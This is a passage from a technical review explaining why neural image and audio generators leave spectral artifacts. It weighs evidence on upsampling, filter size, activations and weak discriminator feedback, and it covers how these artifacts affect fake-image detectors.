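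The theory also predicts the number of peaks. Encodec, a similar network, has layers with strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which multiply to 320. Repeatedly copying the average then gives 320/2 + 1 = 161 possible peaks, counting the original one at zero frequency. The paper's plots of Encodec's successive layers show peaks at the predicted frequencies.

*A Fourier Explanation* concludes that the artifacts depend on the architecture and not on the data or the weights, and *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) repeats the claim. This is well supported for the positions of the peaks, but their heights depend on the learned filter, which scales each copy of the spectrum, as *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) notes for speech generators. *A Fourier Explanation* itself gives an example of a filter that would cancel every peak except the one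 at zero frequency. Its weights are all equal, and there are as many of them as the stride. Four ordinary training runs therefore show only that training usually leaves the peaks in place.

### Filters too small to correct the spectrum

Durall and colleagues tested whether learned filters can correct the frequency errors that upsampling introduces. They used an autoencoder that shrinks a photograph to half its width and height and then restores it with a single upsampling layer. They trained it without a discriminator, using the squared difference from the original pixels as the loss. The output had far too much power at high frequencies when the layer used transposed convolution, and too little when it used interpolation followed by a convolution.

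Squared error gives little weight to weak high frequencies, so the loss could have caused the errors in the spectrum. Durall and colleagues therefore added a penalty for differences between the spectral profiles of the output and of real images. A single layer of 3 by 3 filters still couldn't correct the spectrum, however heavily they weighted the penalty. They then tried filters from 3 by 3 to 11 by 11, in one layer or three. Three layers of 3 by 3 filters also failed, but three layers of 5 by 5 filters greatly reduced the error.

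This is the best evidence that the generator can be the obstacle. The penalty measured the spectral error directly and passed its gradient to the network, so there was no equivalent of a blind spot, yet the small filters still failed. The result also fits the argument about filter width. Three consecutive 3 by 3 layers combine values from a 7 by 7 area, while three 5 by 5 layers combine values from a 13 by 13 area. However, a 5 by 5 filter also has 25 weights, compared with 9 in a 3 by 3 filter, so the gain could come partly from the extra parameters.

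Later work from the same research group also supports this view. Agnihotri and colleagues studied networks that restore degraded photographs. When they replaced the usual 2 by 2 or 3 by 3 upsampling filters with filters of 7 by 7 or larger, the repeated peaks in the spectrum became weaker. They expected very large filters to be harder to train and to lose local detail, so they paired their 11 by 11 filters with 3 by 3 ones.

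It is less clear how far the autoencoder result carries over to GANs, because the autoencoder had one upsampling layer and very few filters after it, whereas a large generator has many layers that can compensate. Durall and colleagues later used the three 5 by 5 layers in GANs, but combined them with the penalty.

### Why a small filter can't adjust one frequency alone

Khayatkhoei and Elgammal turned the intuition about small filters into a theorem. A 5 by 5 filter has 25 weights, while an image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 frequency coefficients. The filter's responses at those frequencies can't all vary independently, so changing one also changes its neighbours. For a filter of k by k weights in a layer whose output is d by d, the correlation between the responses at two diagonally adjacent frequencies is

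sin²(πk/d) / (k² · sin²(π/d))

For a 5 by 5 filter, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.73 in a 16 by 16 layer and 0.995 in a 128 by 128 layer. It assumes randomly drawn, independent weights, but Khayatkhoei and Elgammal measured correlations close to the predicted values in a trained GAN.

They then argue that this puts high frequencies at a disadvantage. Every layer can shape the coarse structure of an image, but only the last, high-resolution layers can shape its finest detail without relying on copied spectra. A filter of fixed size has the least control over individual frequencies in those layers. Coarse structure also passes through more filters before the output, and together these act like one much wider filter.

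The theorem is a weaker explanation of errors in the spectral profile. Adjacent frequencies on a larger grid are closer together in cycles per pixel, so any filter of fixed size would respond to them more similarly. A photograph's profile is smooth, and matching a smooth curve doesn't require separate control of neighbouring frequencies. The theorem fits better with a failure to reproduce intricate high-frequency patterns, and it doesn't predict whether the power at the top of the spectrum will be too high or too low.

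### Swapping the high and low frequencies

To separate the effect of a component's frequency from that of its strength, Khayatkhoei and Elgammal multiplied every image by cos(π(x + y)), which alternates between +1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern. This swaps the low and high frequencies. Multiplying again restores the image exactly, so the swapped dataset contains the same information as the original. A GAN with no frequency bias should learn both datasets equally well.

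They trained three GANs, the fairly simple WGAN-GP and the larger ProGAN and StyleGAN2, on 128 by 128 pixel images of celebrity faces and bedrooms. In a further test, they trained on the swapped images but multiplied the generator's output by the same checkerboard before passing it to the discriminator. This let the generator produce ordinary images while the discriminator still judged swapped ones. The table gives the FID averaged over three training runs. They restored all swapped images before scoring.

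| GAN and dataset | Original images | Swapped images | Swapped images, with the checkerboard step in the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, faces | 20.97 | 328.72 | 20.70 |
| ProGAN, faces | 8.66 | 23.12 | 17.91 |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 6.08 | 343.57 | 7.17 |
| WGAN-GP, bedrooms | 55.14 | 283.02 | 59.81 |
| ProGAN, bedrooms | 36.65 | 69.03 | 54.64 |
| StyleGAN2, bedrooms | 22.49 | 260.84 | 67.85 |

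All three GANs did much worse on the swapped images, even though the high frequencies were now the strong ones, so the weakness of high frequencies can't fully explain why GANs struggle with them. The checkerboard step then recovered most of the lost performance for WGAN-GP and StyleGAN2, with no change to the discriminator. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal conclude that a discriminator can guide a capable generator towards high frequencies, and that the bias lies mainly in the generator.

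WGAN-GP's collapse comes from the way it upsamples. Its last upsampling step copies neighbours, and only one 5 by 5 convolution and a fixed squashing function follow. Copying neighbours sets the highest frequency to zero, and the convolution cannot make it nonzero again. The swap had moved each image's average brightness to that frequency, so this generator could hardly have produced the swapped images under any discriminator. ProGAN also copies neighbours, but it has nonlinear steps between its last convolutions, which can create new frequencies, and its scores worsened far less.

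The test therefore clearly shows that upsampling can limit a generator, but it is an extreme case. The swapped images have most of their power at the highest frequencies, where photographs have only a little.

For a similar reason, the test does not fully support the conclusion about the discriminator. The high frequencies in the swapped images were strong, so the test shows that a discriminator can use strong high frequencies, but it could still neglect the weak ones in ordinary photographs. The checkerboard step also did not always close the gap between swapped and original images. StyleGAN2 reached only 67.85 on swapped bedrooms, against 22.49 on the originals, and ProGAN recovered less than half of what it had lost on either dataset. Something besides the generator's difficulty with high frequencies probably contributed to the gap.

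Large GANs nevertheless produce convincing hair and fabric. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal attribute this partly to resolution. Feathers that change from white to black and back 64 times across a picture reach the Nyquist frequency at a width of 128 pixels, but at 1,024 pixels each cycle takes up 16 pixels, and the generator can reproduce it easily. Finer detail remains difficult. When they trained StyleGAN2 on 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images of Koch snowflakes, fractals with detail at many scales, it matched the low frequencies much more accurately than the high ones.

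### A high-frequency artifact with another source

Parts of a generator other than upsampling can also distort the top of the spectrum. In *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a slight rise at the very end of the spectral profile, where a photograph's profile keeps falling. The rise occurs in GANs, diffusion models and other generators, including many whose last upsampling step inserts no zeros. They attribute it to the nonlinear steps between convolutions. A convolution can only strengthen or weaken the frequencies it receives, but a nonlinear step creates new ones. For example, squaring a wave produces a wave of twice the frequency.

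They tested this on the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion by reconstructing photographs. With the trained weights, power rose at the end of the profile by 0.14 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 38%. Replacing the nonlinear steps with steps that pass their input through unchanged reduced the rise to 0.00, even though the upsampling layers were still in place. With the nonlinear steps restored and random weights, the rise was 0.06. Training therefore more than doubled the rise on the logarithmic scale, whereas the checkerboard is most obvious in an untrained network.

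## The view that the artifacts are an avoidable design choice

If upsampling creates the excess of high frequencies, another kind of upsampling might prevent it. *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung, 2021) tested this by changing a single step near the end of several GANs. The paper disputes a general claim about generative networks. Dzanic and colleagues had described a "systematic shortcoming" in how these networks reproduce high frequencies, and Durall and colleagues had called the failure independent of the architecture. Even a few ordinary GANs whose spectra fade as a photograph's does would refute that claim.

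### Why the last upsampling step

A pixel grid can't hold a pattern finer than its pixels. In a GAN that makes 128 by 128 pixel images, the last upsampling step enlarges a 64 by 64 feature map. The finest checkerboard on that map becomes a checkerboard with squares two pixels wide. On the spectral profile, this pattern is at r = 0.5, while a one-pixel checkerboard is at r = 1. Dzanic and colleagues had measured the discrepancy from r = 0.75 to r = 1. Chandrasegaran and colleagues reasoned that the earlier layers can't be directly responsible for power in that range, so they studied only the last upsampling step.

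They split that step into a scaling operation, which has no learned weights, and a convolution after it, and kept the transposed convolutions in the earlier layers. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies each value, while bilinear scaling averages adjacent values. Both weaken the copies of the spectrum that zero insertion leaves.

### One change, 39 training runs

The main experiments trained DCGAN, LSGAN and WGAN-GP on celebrity faces at 128 by 128 pixels. In these experiments, the three GANs shared an architecture and differed in their loss functions. The original generators ended in a transposed convolution with a 4 by 4 filter. Chandrasegaran and colleagues tried 12 replacements for this layer: each of the three scalings, followed by either a single 3 by 3, 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 convolution or three 5 by 5 convolutions. Including the original, each GAN had 13 versions, all with the same discriminator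 architecture.

The replacements with zero insertion were a control to separate the effect of the scaling from that of the filter. The new versions needed filters of odd size, which could have changed the spectrum on their own.

All 15 runs with zero insertion had too much power at the highest frequencies, whatever the filter. Of the 24 runs with nearest-neighbour or bilinear scaling, 22 avoided the discrepancy. Smaller tests on bedroom photographs, and on an autoencoder for 512 by 512 pixel faces, gave the same result. Results were mixed for StarGAN, which edits attributes such as hair colour. At 256 by 256 pixels, bilinear scaling matched the photographs but nearest-neighbour scaling did not. Chandrasegaran and colleagues don't explain this difference, and they don't claim that the change works in every case.

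This is better causal evidence than a comparison between different GANs, because the runs differ only in one operation, which has no learned parameters. It refutes the claim that the excess is inherent. But the GANs were weak, with FIDs from 43 to 94, while Khayatkhoei and Elgammal got 8.66 from ProGAN on celebrity faces of the same size. The better spectrum also came with a worse FID than that of zero insertion with the same filter. In 11 of the 12 combinations of GAN and filter, zero insertion had the lowest FID of the three scalings.

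### A classifier that never saw the new images

Chandrasegaran and colleagues then trained Dzanic's classifier on photographs and on images from the original version of each GAN, and tested it on the changed versions. These are the results for a single 5 by 5 convolution, with the share of generated images that the classifier detected:

| Scaling | DCGAN: detected | DCGAN: FID | LSGAN: detected | LSGAN: FID | WGAN-GP: detected | WGAN-GP: FID |
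|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero insertion | 84.82% | 69.14 | 88.16% | 60.29 | 99.75% | 47.73 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.09% | 87.52 | 0.34% | 70.69 | 0.14% | 48.69 |
| Bilinear | 0% | 84.65 | 0.10% | 78.66 | 0.20% | 52.18 |

More training data didn't improve detection, nor did using a support vector machine or a small neural network. A support vector machine given the whole profile detected 10.85% of the images from one changed GAN and about 1% or less from the others.

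This is a serious failure for forensics, since a forger could escape detection by changing one layer. But the failure is much weaker evidence that the new spectra match those of photographs. Suppose photographs have a strength of 1 at the highest frequencies and the original fakes have 10. A classifier trained on these two groups puts its boundary between them, so it labels a fake with a strength of 0.2 as a photograph. After retraining on the new fakes, it might separate 0.2 from 1 just as easily.

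In the experiment, for example, the profile of DCGAN with nearest-neighbour scaling and three convolutions did not match, yet the classifier detected only 0.16% of its images. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023) describes a similar failure, in which a spectral classifier had learned to detect a three-by-three grid of spots and labelled everything else as real, including images from GANs that leave other patterns.

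Schwarz and colleagues retrained the classifier for each generator and tested it on 200 images. On a reduced version of ProGAN, which uses nearest-neighbour upsampling, it reached 72% accuracy for faces of 64 by 64 pixels and 88% for cats of 128 by 128. On StyleGAN2, which uses bilinear upsampling, it reached 92% for cats, 92% for dogs and 99% for faces, at resolutions from 256 to 1,024 pixels. StyleGAN2's spectral profile even has a peak at the highest frequencies, which bilinear upsampling should prevent. So interpolation does not always remove the artifacts, even from the spectral profile.

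### What an averaged curve can hide

Chandrasegaran and colleagues knew of no good measure of whether two profiles matched, so they judged by eye, using averages over 4,000 images. They describe three of the 24 interpolated runs as irregular, but they count 22 successes, which leaves only two failures. The method of averaging can also affect the result. Schwarz and colleagues found that StyleGAN2's peak was significant when they averaged the spectra and then took the logarithm, but not when they took the logarithm of each spectrum before averaging.

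The profile also averages over all directions, which can hide a grid pattern. On a 128 by 128 pixel image, a pattern that repeats every four pixels horizontally and vertically puts four spots at r = 0.5, on a ring of about 284 coefficients. If each spot has ten times the power of its neighbours, the ring's average rises by only about 13%. The earlier transposed convolutions, which Chandrasegaran and colleagues left in place, could produce such a pattern. It would also fall outside the range they concentrated on, from 0.75 to 1.

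Two-dimensional spectra do reveal grids like this. In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) removed the visible content of each image with a denoising filter and averaged what was left over 1,000 images per generator. Every generator they tested left artifacts. Some newer ones had weaker peaks, but those usually still left a regular pattern in the correlations between nearby pixels.

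### Three StyleGANs without zero insertion

Frank and colleagues avoided two of these weaknesses in an experiment by retraining the classifier for each generator and giving it every coefficient of the cosine transform. They trained StyleGAN three times on 256 by 256 pixel bedroom photographs, with a different upsampling method each time. One version only copied neighbouring values. The standard bilinear version also applied the filter (1, 2, 1) after copying, and the binomial version applied (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) instead. At three quarters of the Nyquist frequency, the bilinear filter lets through about 15% of a wave's amplitude and the binomial filter about 2%.

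| Upsampling | Linear classifier, pixels | Linear classifier, frequencies | Small convolutional network, frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 74.77% | 98.24% | 100% |
| Bilinear | 62.13% | 85.96% | 100% |
| Binomial | 52.64% | 84.20% | 100% |

Stronger smoothing made the images harder to classify, which supports the idea that upsampling causes the pattern. But switching from bilinear to binomial upsampling lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by less than two points, although the averaged spectrum looked much cleaner. To find out what the classifier was still using, Frank and colleagues trained another linear classifier with a penalty that pushes unimportant weights to zero. For the binomial version, the remaining weights formed a grid.

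The perfect scores in the last column show that all three StyleGANs produce images that differ from photographs, but a convolutional network could be using any difference, including one unrelated to upsampling. The grid of weights is better evidence that some of the upsampling pattern survives.

By then the leading GANs had made the design choice that Chandrasegaran and colleagues recommend. ProGAN, BigGAN and StyleGAN all replaced transposed convolution with interpolation, which had dealt with visible checkerboards. When Frank and colleagues compared images of dogs from such GANs, they still often found grids in the spectra. Their linear classifier also identified StyleGAN faces with 100% accuracy, even though the generator used bilinear upsampling.

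*Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) explains why interpolation leaves a trace. Nearest-neighbour upsampling from 4 by 4 to 8 by 8 leaves the original pixels visible as blocks, so later layers can distinguish odd positions from even ones. Bilinear filters make the blocks fainter but don't remove them, and the generator can learn to amplify what remains. Karras and colleagues' own generator needed filters that weaken unwanted frequencies by more than 100 decibels, a factor of 100,000 in amplitude.

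In audio, too, a different upsampling layer can replace one artifact with another. *dCoNNear* (2025) compares upsampling methods in networks that imitate human hearing. Nearest-neighbour upsampling avoided the steady tones that transposed convolution adds, but after training it still produced extra peaks in response to a pure tone.

Even after a spectral pattern is completely removed, detectors may still recognize the images as generated. In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) erased the regular peaks from images made by eight newer generators. A simple detector that measured only those peaks lost 83% to 97% of its detections on average, depending on the spacing of the peaks. Of five neural detectors that had worked well on the original images, only one lost about half of its detections, and three lost less than a tenth.

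### A rise at the very end of the spectrum

Li and colleagues, in their 2026 work on the spectral tail, accept that better scaling in the last step can largely remove the discrepancy that Chandrasegaran and colleagues studied. The rise they describe is smaller and more local. They measure it as

Δ = log₁₀ S(1) − min log₁₀ S(r)

where S is the profile and the minimum runs over its last part. A profile that falls all the way has Δ = 0. A generator can have too much or too little power across the high frequencies as a whole and still show this final rise.

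Activations, the nonlinear steps that they hold responsible, can undo the benefit of interpolation, as a row of eight pixels shows. Copying neighbours turns 1, 3, 2, 4 into

1, 1, 3, 3, 2, 2, 4, 4

This row has nothing at the Nyquist frequency, because the odd and even positions have the same sum. Now let a convolution subtract each value from the next, wrapping around at the end:

0, 2, 0, −1, 0, 2, 0, −3

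Both sets of positions sum to zero, so there is still nothing at the Nyquist frequency. ReLU, a common activation, then replaces negative values with zero:

0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0

The values at one set of positions now sum to 4, and those at the other sum to 0. The row has gained a component at the Nyquist frequency that is as strong as its average, even though no zeros were inserted. The edges between copied blocks always fall in the same positions, and the activation has turned them into a regular pattern.

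Li and colleagues prove a more general result for polynomial activations. If the highest frequency in a signal is M, with coefficient c, then a polynomial of degree d with leading coefficient a produces a highest frequency of dM, with coefficient a·cᵈ, because multiplying waves adds their frequencies. Over L layers the highest frequency can grow by a factor of dᴸ if no convolution blocks it. The new component may be very weak, since squaring a coefficient of 0.1 leaves 0.01, so the learned filters largely determine whether it remains.

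The proof assumes a continuous signal, in which frequencies can rise without limit. A pixel grid has a highest frequency, so activations cause aliasing, as *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) points out. On a row of eight pixels, squaring a wave of two cycles produces one of four cycles, the Nyquist frequency. Squaring a wave of three cycles produces one of six, which the grid can't distinguish from two. So the theorem explains how activations create high frequencies, but not why the extra power should collect at the end of the profile.

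The experiments are more persuasive. Removing the activations from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder eliminated the rise in reconstructed photographs. Li and colleagues repeated the test with pink noise, random noise whose power falls with frequency, to rule out an effect of image content. The noise had no rise before it entered the autoencoder. Passing it through the trained autoencoder produced a rise of 0.12, compared with 0.04 with random weights and 0.01 without activations. Replacing the original activations with ReLU made the rise larger. Eight other autoencoders and similar networks behaved similarly.

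However, removing every activation turns a trained network into a linear filter that nobody trained, so the rise could have disappeared partly because of other damage to the network. Li and colleagues also observed the rise in GAN images but did not repeat the removal test on a GAN's generator. Activations are therefore a plausible but unproven cause of StyleGAN2's peak.

Activations can also contribute to the older artifact. According to *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (2025), they can shift the average of a signal, and transposed convolution then copies this shift into the high frequencies.

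The rise helps detectors. Li and colleagues added a training signal based on part of the profile to an image detector that averaged 94.2% across nine benchmarks. Using the range from 0.6 to 0.9 improved the score by 0.3 points, while using the narrower range from 0.9 to 1 improved it by 2.1. Some of the rise also survived JPEG compression at quality 60.

This artifact might be avoidable as well. Karras and colleagues also identify activations as the only operation in their generator that creates new frequencies. Their StyleGAN3 doubles the resolution before each activation, and afterwards filters out the highest frequencies and shrinks the result again. They did this to stop hair and fur from sticking to fixed pixel positions when a face moves, but they didn't test whether it corrects the spectrum. Corvi and colleagues included StyleGAN3 in their survey and found artifacts in every generator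 they tested.

### The same discriminator in every run

Chandrasegaran and colleagues kept the discriminator's design fixed and found that whether the excess appeared depended on the scaling operation. Zero insertion was therefore a cause of the excess in those GANs, but this doesn't explain why training against the discriminator didn't remove it. In all 15 runs with zero insertion, the discriminator received images with the excess throughout training, and the excess was still there at the end.

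The 22 successful runs don't show that the discriminator can correct a spectrum either. Interpolation favours images with little high-frequency power, and photographs have little of it, as Schwarz and colleagues point out. The generator may have matched the photographs because its spectrum started out close to theirs. The same preference would make it harder for the generator to match images with strong high frequencies, such as Khayatkhoei and Elgammal's swapped images.

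Chandrasegaran and colleagues suggest that GAN training does not directly push the filters to match the spectrum, because the objective contains no spectral requirement. This can be true when the discriminator barely responds to high frequencies, but with an ideal discriminator, any difference in the spectra would affect the objective. The generator's limits could also explain the artifacts. However, three layers of 5 by 5 filters greatly reduced the error in Durall's autoencoder when a penalty measured the spectrum directly, while three such layers after zero insertion did not remove the excess when only a discriminator guided training. The comparison is loose because the networks and their tasks differ, but it suggests that the discriminator corrects the spectrum only weakly.

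## The view that the discriminator gives too little correction

Training against a discriminator should reduce any excess of high frequencies that upsampling creates. Chen and colleagues argue that this fails because the discriminator is barely sensitive to high frequencies. They attribute this to its downsampling layers, which they say lose fine detail and give the generator no useful gradient for it.

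They tested StyleGAN's discriminator on 1,000 photographs, changing the strength of the high frequencies in each one over bands of different widths. The discriminator's average output across the photographs stayed roughly the same unless they altered a wide band.

A blind spot would produce this result, but other explanations are possible. The output could have risen for some photographs and fallen for others. Chen and colleagues also changed the photographs' own detail rather than inserting the pattern StyleGAN leaves. A photograph with slightly stronger detail looks like one taken with a sharper lens, and a discriminator trained to tell photographs from StyleGAN's images is unlikely to reject it. And the generator learns from the gradient at generated images, which could be steep even if the output is flat around photographs.

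The discriminator responded to wide bands, so it could detect some high frequencies. But a wider band also contains more power, so the test can't distinguish high frequencies that downsampling discards from those that are too weak to matter. Schwarz and colleagues later found that this weakness was the main obstacle.

### What pooling erases and what a filter can save

If a network blurs before downsampling, it removes the high frequencies, which would otherwise turn into false low ones. For example, without blurring, a wave with three cycles in eight pixels looks like a wave with one cycle after the network drops every second pixel. Chen and colleagues demonstrated both effects by sharpening a photograph and then shrinking the original and the sharpened version. With blurring, the two spectra hardly differed, while plain averaging produced false patterns on a shirt. They add that each further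 downsampling layer widens the range of lost frequencies.

Every two-by-two block of a one-pixel checkerboard has two white and two black pixels, so it averages to mid-grey. A discriminator that starts by averaging these blocks therefore can't distinguish the checkerboard from flat grey.

Now let a convolution come first, with a filter that matches the pattern:

| | |
|---|---|
| +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 |

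On the checkerboard, this filter outputs 4 where its signs match the pixels and −4 one position further along. On flat grey it outputs 0. The result then depends on what happens before the averaging:

| Steps | Checkerboard | Flat grey |
|---|---|---|
| Average the pixels | 0 | 0 |
| Filter, then average | 4 and −4 average to 0 | 0 |
| Filter, apply ReLU, then average | 4 and 0 average to 2 | 0 |

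Once ReLU has removed the negative values, averaging or blurring leaves a steady signal. For example, an even mixture of 4s and 0s blurs to 2. This matters for StyleGAN because its discriminator blurs its feature maps, not the image. Chen and colleagues shrank the photographs directly in their demonstration, so they left out the ReLU step, which can preserve the information.

A faint checkerboard on top of a picture is harder to preserve through averaging. At a strength of 0.01, it produces filter outputs of 0.04 and −0.04. If the picture's own content adds 0.1 to each, they become 0.14 and 0.06. ReLU changes neither, and their average is 0.1, the same as without the checkerboard. In a smooth area where the picture adds nothing, ReLU sets the negative output to 0, so the average is 0.02 instead of 0. A single filter of this kind would therefore detect a faint pattern mainly in smooth areas,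 although filters with other thresholds could detect it elsewhere.

Trained networks can learn to keep fine detail in this way. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) gave networks 32 by 32 pixel wave patterns with 400 different frequencies, random positions and added noise. A 20-layer network with repeated downsampling identified the frequency with 99.2% accuracy, even though more than half of the frequency components in its intermediate maps were aliased. Networks of this type also did better than fully connected ones, which don't downsample. When the patterns were noisier, adding channels helped but adding layers did not. Ribeiro and Schön suggest that the channels carry overlapping information that later layers can use to recover the original frequency.

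So downsampling doesn't have to cause a blind spot. But the waves in this test were stronger than the noise, and training directly rewarded the network for telling frequencies apart. A GAN's discriminator receives much fainter patterns and can lower its loss in many other ways. Early downsampling also seems to hurt performance somewhat in practice. *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?* (2021) compares forensic detectors, and the best variant avoids downsampling in its first block of layers.

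### A GAN that couldn't learn one checkerboard

Chen and colleagues also built a toy GAN and trained it on a single 16 by 16 pixel image of a checkerboard. The generator only had to produce that image for every random input, but it still couldn't after 10,000 training steps. When they added a single-layer spectral classifier, the same generator reproduced the image well.

This looks like strong support for their diagnosis, but the details point away from lost information. The toy discriminator applies a 3 by 3 convolution and ReLU before its first averaging step, so it can save a checkerboard in the way described above. The spectral classifier also never gives the generator a direction of its own. Chen and colleagues found that its gradient was not useful for training and blocked it. With the weighting they used, the generator's gradient for an image x becomes

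−1/(D(x) + C(x)) · ∇ₓD(x) · J

where C(x) is the spectral classifier's estimate that x is real. In the ordinary GAN, the first factor is −1/D(x). The classifier changes only how much each image counts, and it reweights the discriminator's own training in a similar way.

The direction of the correction therefore still comes from the discriminator. Reweighting could not have recovered the checkerboard if the discriminator's architecture had erased it. The generator's upsampling can't have made success impossible either, because the successful version used the same generator. The ordinary toy GAN must have failed because of how training used the available information. One small network and one image can't show how often this happens in large GANs, but the result fits weak correction better than a complete inability to detect the pattern.

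Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of lost information more directly, using SNGAN, a GAN that limits how steeply its discriminator's output can change. They replaced average pooling in the discriminator with a wavelet transform, which loses no information because it splits each feature map into a half-size average and three half-size maps of fine detail. FID got worse on all three datasets, rising from 25.87 to 148.05 on bedroom photographs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra detail and noise made it harder for the network to learn what the images depict. Keeping every frequency was not enough to produce a better GAN, though the artifacts could still have shrunk, since FID is a poor measure of the spectrum.

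### Patterns that come from the discriminator's gradient

A discriminator can also add its own pattern. Computing the gradient of a strided convolution requires a transposed convolution, so the uneven overlap that produces checkerboards in a generator can occur in ∇ₓD(x).

For example, if the first layer slides a filter of three ones along a row of pixels in steps of two, and the discriminator adds up the results, the gradient alternates between 1 and 2 from pixel to pixel. A step along this gradient brightens every second pixel twice as much as its neighbours, whatever the image contains.

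*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* reports that the discriminator gives too little correction in some GANs. When the generator was biased neither for nor against checkerboards, a discriminator with a stride of 2 in its first layer led to strong patterns that repeated every two pixels. The patterns were very mild when the first layer was an ordinary convolution. Odena and colleagues compared sample images by eye and left open how much the effect matters more widely.

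Given this finding, the discriminator may be pushing the generator towards a checkerboard as well as failing to correct its mistakes. The pattern's survival after training also suggests weak correction, because a good discriminator should learn to reject a pattern that photographs don't have. The finding also means that replacing the generator's upsampling might not remove every checkerboard. Downsampling by skipping positions preserves some fine detail that averaging would erase, but it can make the gradient uneven.

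### Evidence that discriminators do respond to high frequencies

Li, Xia and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Chen's in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*. They argue that discriminators rely too much on high frequencies, and that this prevents the generator from learning the low frequencies that carry most of an image's content.

They tested a trained SNGAN discriminator on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 pixel photographs. They kept the low frequencies of each photograph and replaced the high ones with those of either a generated image or another photograph. The second replacement is a control, because any splice could look unnatural. At every cut-off they tried, the discriminator gave lower average scores to photographs with a generated image's high frequencies.

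The reverse experiment gave a consistent result. Generated images scored higher with a photograph's high frequencies than with those of another generated image. They scored highest with no high frequencies, higher even than unaltered generated images. The discriminator evidently treated the generator's fine detail as a sign of a fake.

Li and colleagues then trained a GAN with the high frequencies filtered out of both real and generated images. Unlike the original discriminator, this GAN's discriminator did not distinguish between the two kinds of splice at cut-offs above 16 (the highest frequency in the image is 22.6). So the original discriminator's response to these frequencies depended on training with them.

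These results show that discriminators aren't always blind to high frequencies, but they don't contradict Chen's experiment as directly as they seem to. Each splice replaced everything above a cut-off, which is often a wide band, and StyleGAN's discriminator responded to wide bands too. Li's splices also contained the generator's real errors, while Chen changed the strength of a photograph's own detail. Image size matters as well, because a 32 by 32 pixel image passes through fewer downsampling layers than a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel face, and at the smaller size even the edges of objects depend on high frequencies.

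Another of Li's experiments shows how much the width of the band matters. It filtered only the generated images during discriminator training, to create an artificial difference from the photographs, while the generator still trained on unfiltered images. A cut-off of 18 removed roughly 10% of the frequency coefficients and ruined training, raising FID from the usual 20.05 to 68. A cut-off of 20 removed about 2% and left FID at 20.07. A spectral classifier would easily detect that the last 2% were missing. The discriminator either did not detect the difference or detected it with little effect on the generator.

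The main evidence that high frequencies harm the rest of the image comes from filtering them out everywhere, so that neither network trained on them. This improved FID for all 15 combinations of three GANs and five datasets. For SNGAN on celebrity faces, FID fell from 12.46 to 7.17. The improvement probably looks larger than it is, because Li and colleagues report the best cut-off for each dataset and FID itself loses some high frequencies. Filtering too much made the results worse. On CIFAR-10, a cut-off of 12 gave an FID of 21.29, slightly worse than without a filter. *F-Drop&Match* (2021) describes a similar method that removes high frequencies from the discriminator's input.

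A result in Li's paper supports the idea of weak correction. Filtering removed all direct feedback about the generator's high frequencies, yet Li's group reports that they fit those of photographs no worse than before. If the ordinary discriminator had been correcting these frequencies effectively, removing its feedback should have made the fit worse. A discriminator can therefore use high frequencies to recognise a fake and still give the generator little help in fixing them. This would also explain why combining the filter with Chen's spectral classifier improved FID more than either did alone, although the two groups had offered nearly opposite diagnoses.

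### Stopping before equilibrium

A more basic objection to blaming the discriminator is that, by the end of training, it may detect artifacts that the generator has not yet removed or can't remove. In theory, the generator is guaranteed to be perfect only at equilibrium, and as Wang and colleagues point out, researchers don't train GANs to that point, so the generator never fully fools the discriminator.

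In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy at telling generated images from real ones reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. This happened even after 25 passes, when the generated images looked remarkably good.

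The new discriminator had little time to memorise photographs in so few steps, so it probably learned a general difference between photographs and generated images. It also worked from pixels, with no Fourier transform. The result doesn't show that the difference was a spectral artifact. It also doesn't show that the original discriminator had learned the difference, because the new one had the advantage of training against a fixed generator.

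Arjovsky and Bottou also explain why a discriminator that detects every fake may not help the generator correct them. If all photographs lie on one sheet in the space of possible images and all generated images lie on another, a perfect discriminator can output 1 on and around the first sheet and 0 on and around the second, with the whole change in between. Slightly changing any pixel of a generated image then has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero, even if the sheets are very close together.

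They prove a bound for discriminators that are nearly perfect. With the original loss, log(1 − D), the chain rule gives a gradient of

−∇ₓD(x) · J / (1 − D(x))

for each generated image. If D and its slope are within ε of those of the perfect discriminator, then ∇ₓD(x) is at most ε in size and 1 − D(x) is at least 1 − ε. The average gradient is therefore smaller than

M · ε / (1 − ε)

where M limits the typical size of the Jacobian J. At ε = 0.01, this is about 1% of M. As the discriminator approaches perfection, the generator stops learning.

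The bound doesn't apply to the altered loss, −log D, which many GANs use, including StyleGAN. With this loss, the gradient is divided by D(x), which is also close to zero for a detected fake, so the gradient need not vanish. Arjovsky and Bottou report that updates still get worse and training becomes very unstable as the discriminator improves. With either loss, a discriminator's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the gradient it provides.

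In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) froze one of BigGAN's two networks at a time. When they froze the generator partway through training, the discriminator slowly reduced its loss towards zero on both real and generated images. When they froze the discriminator instead, the quality of the generated images immediately collapsed, and the discriminator's loss rose to more than 300, from a normal range of 0 to 3. A loss that high means the discriminator was badly wrong, so the generator had quickly found poor images that the fixed discriminator scored as real.

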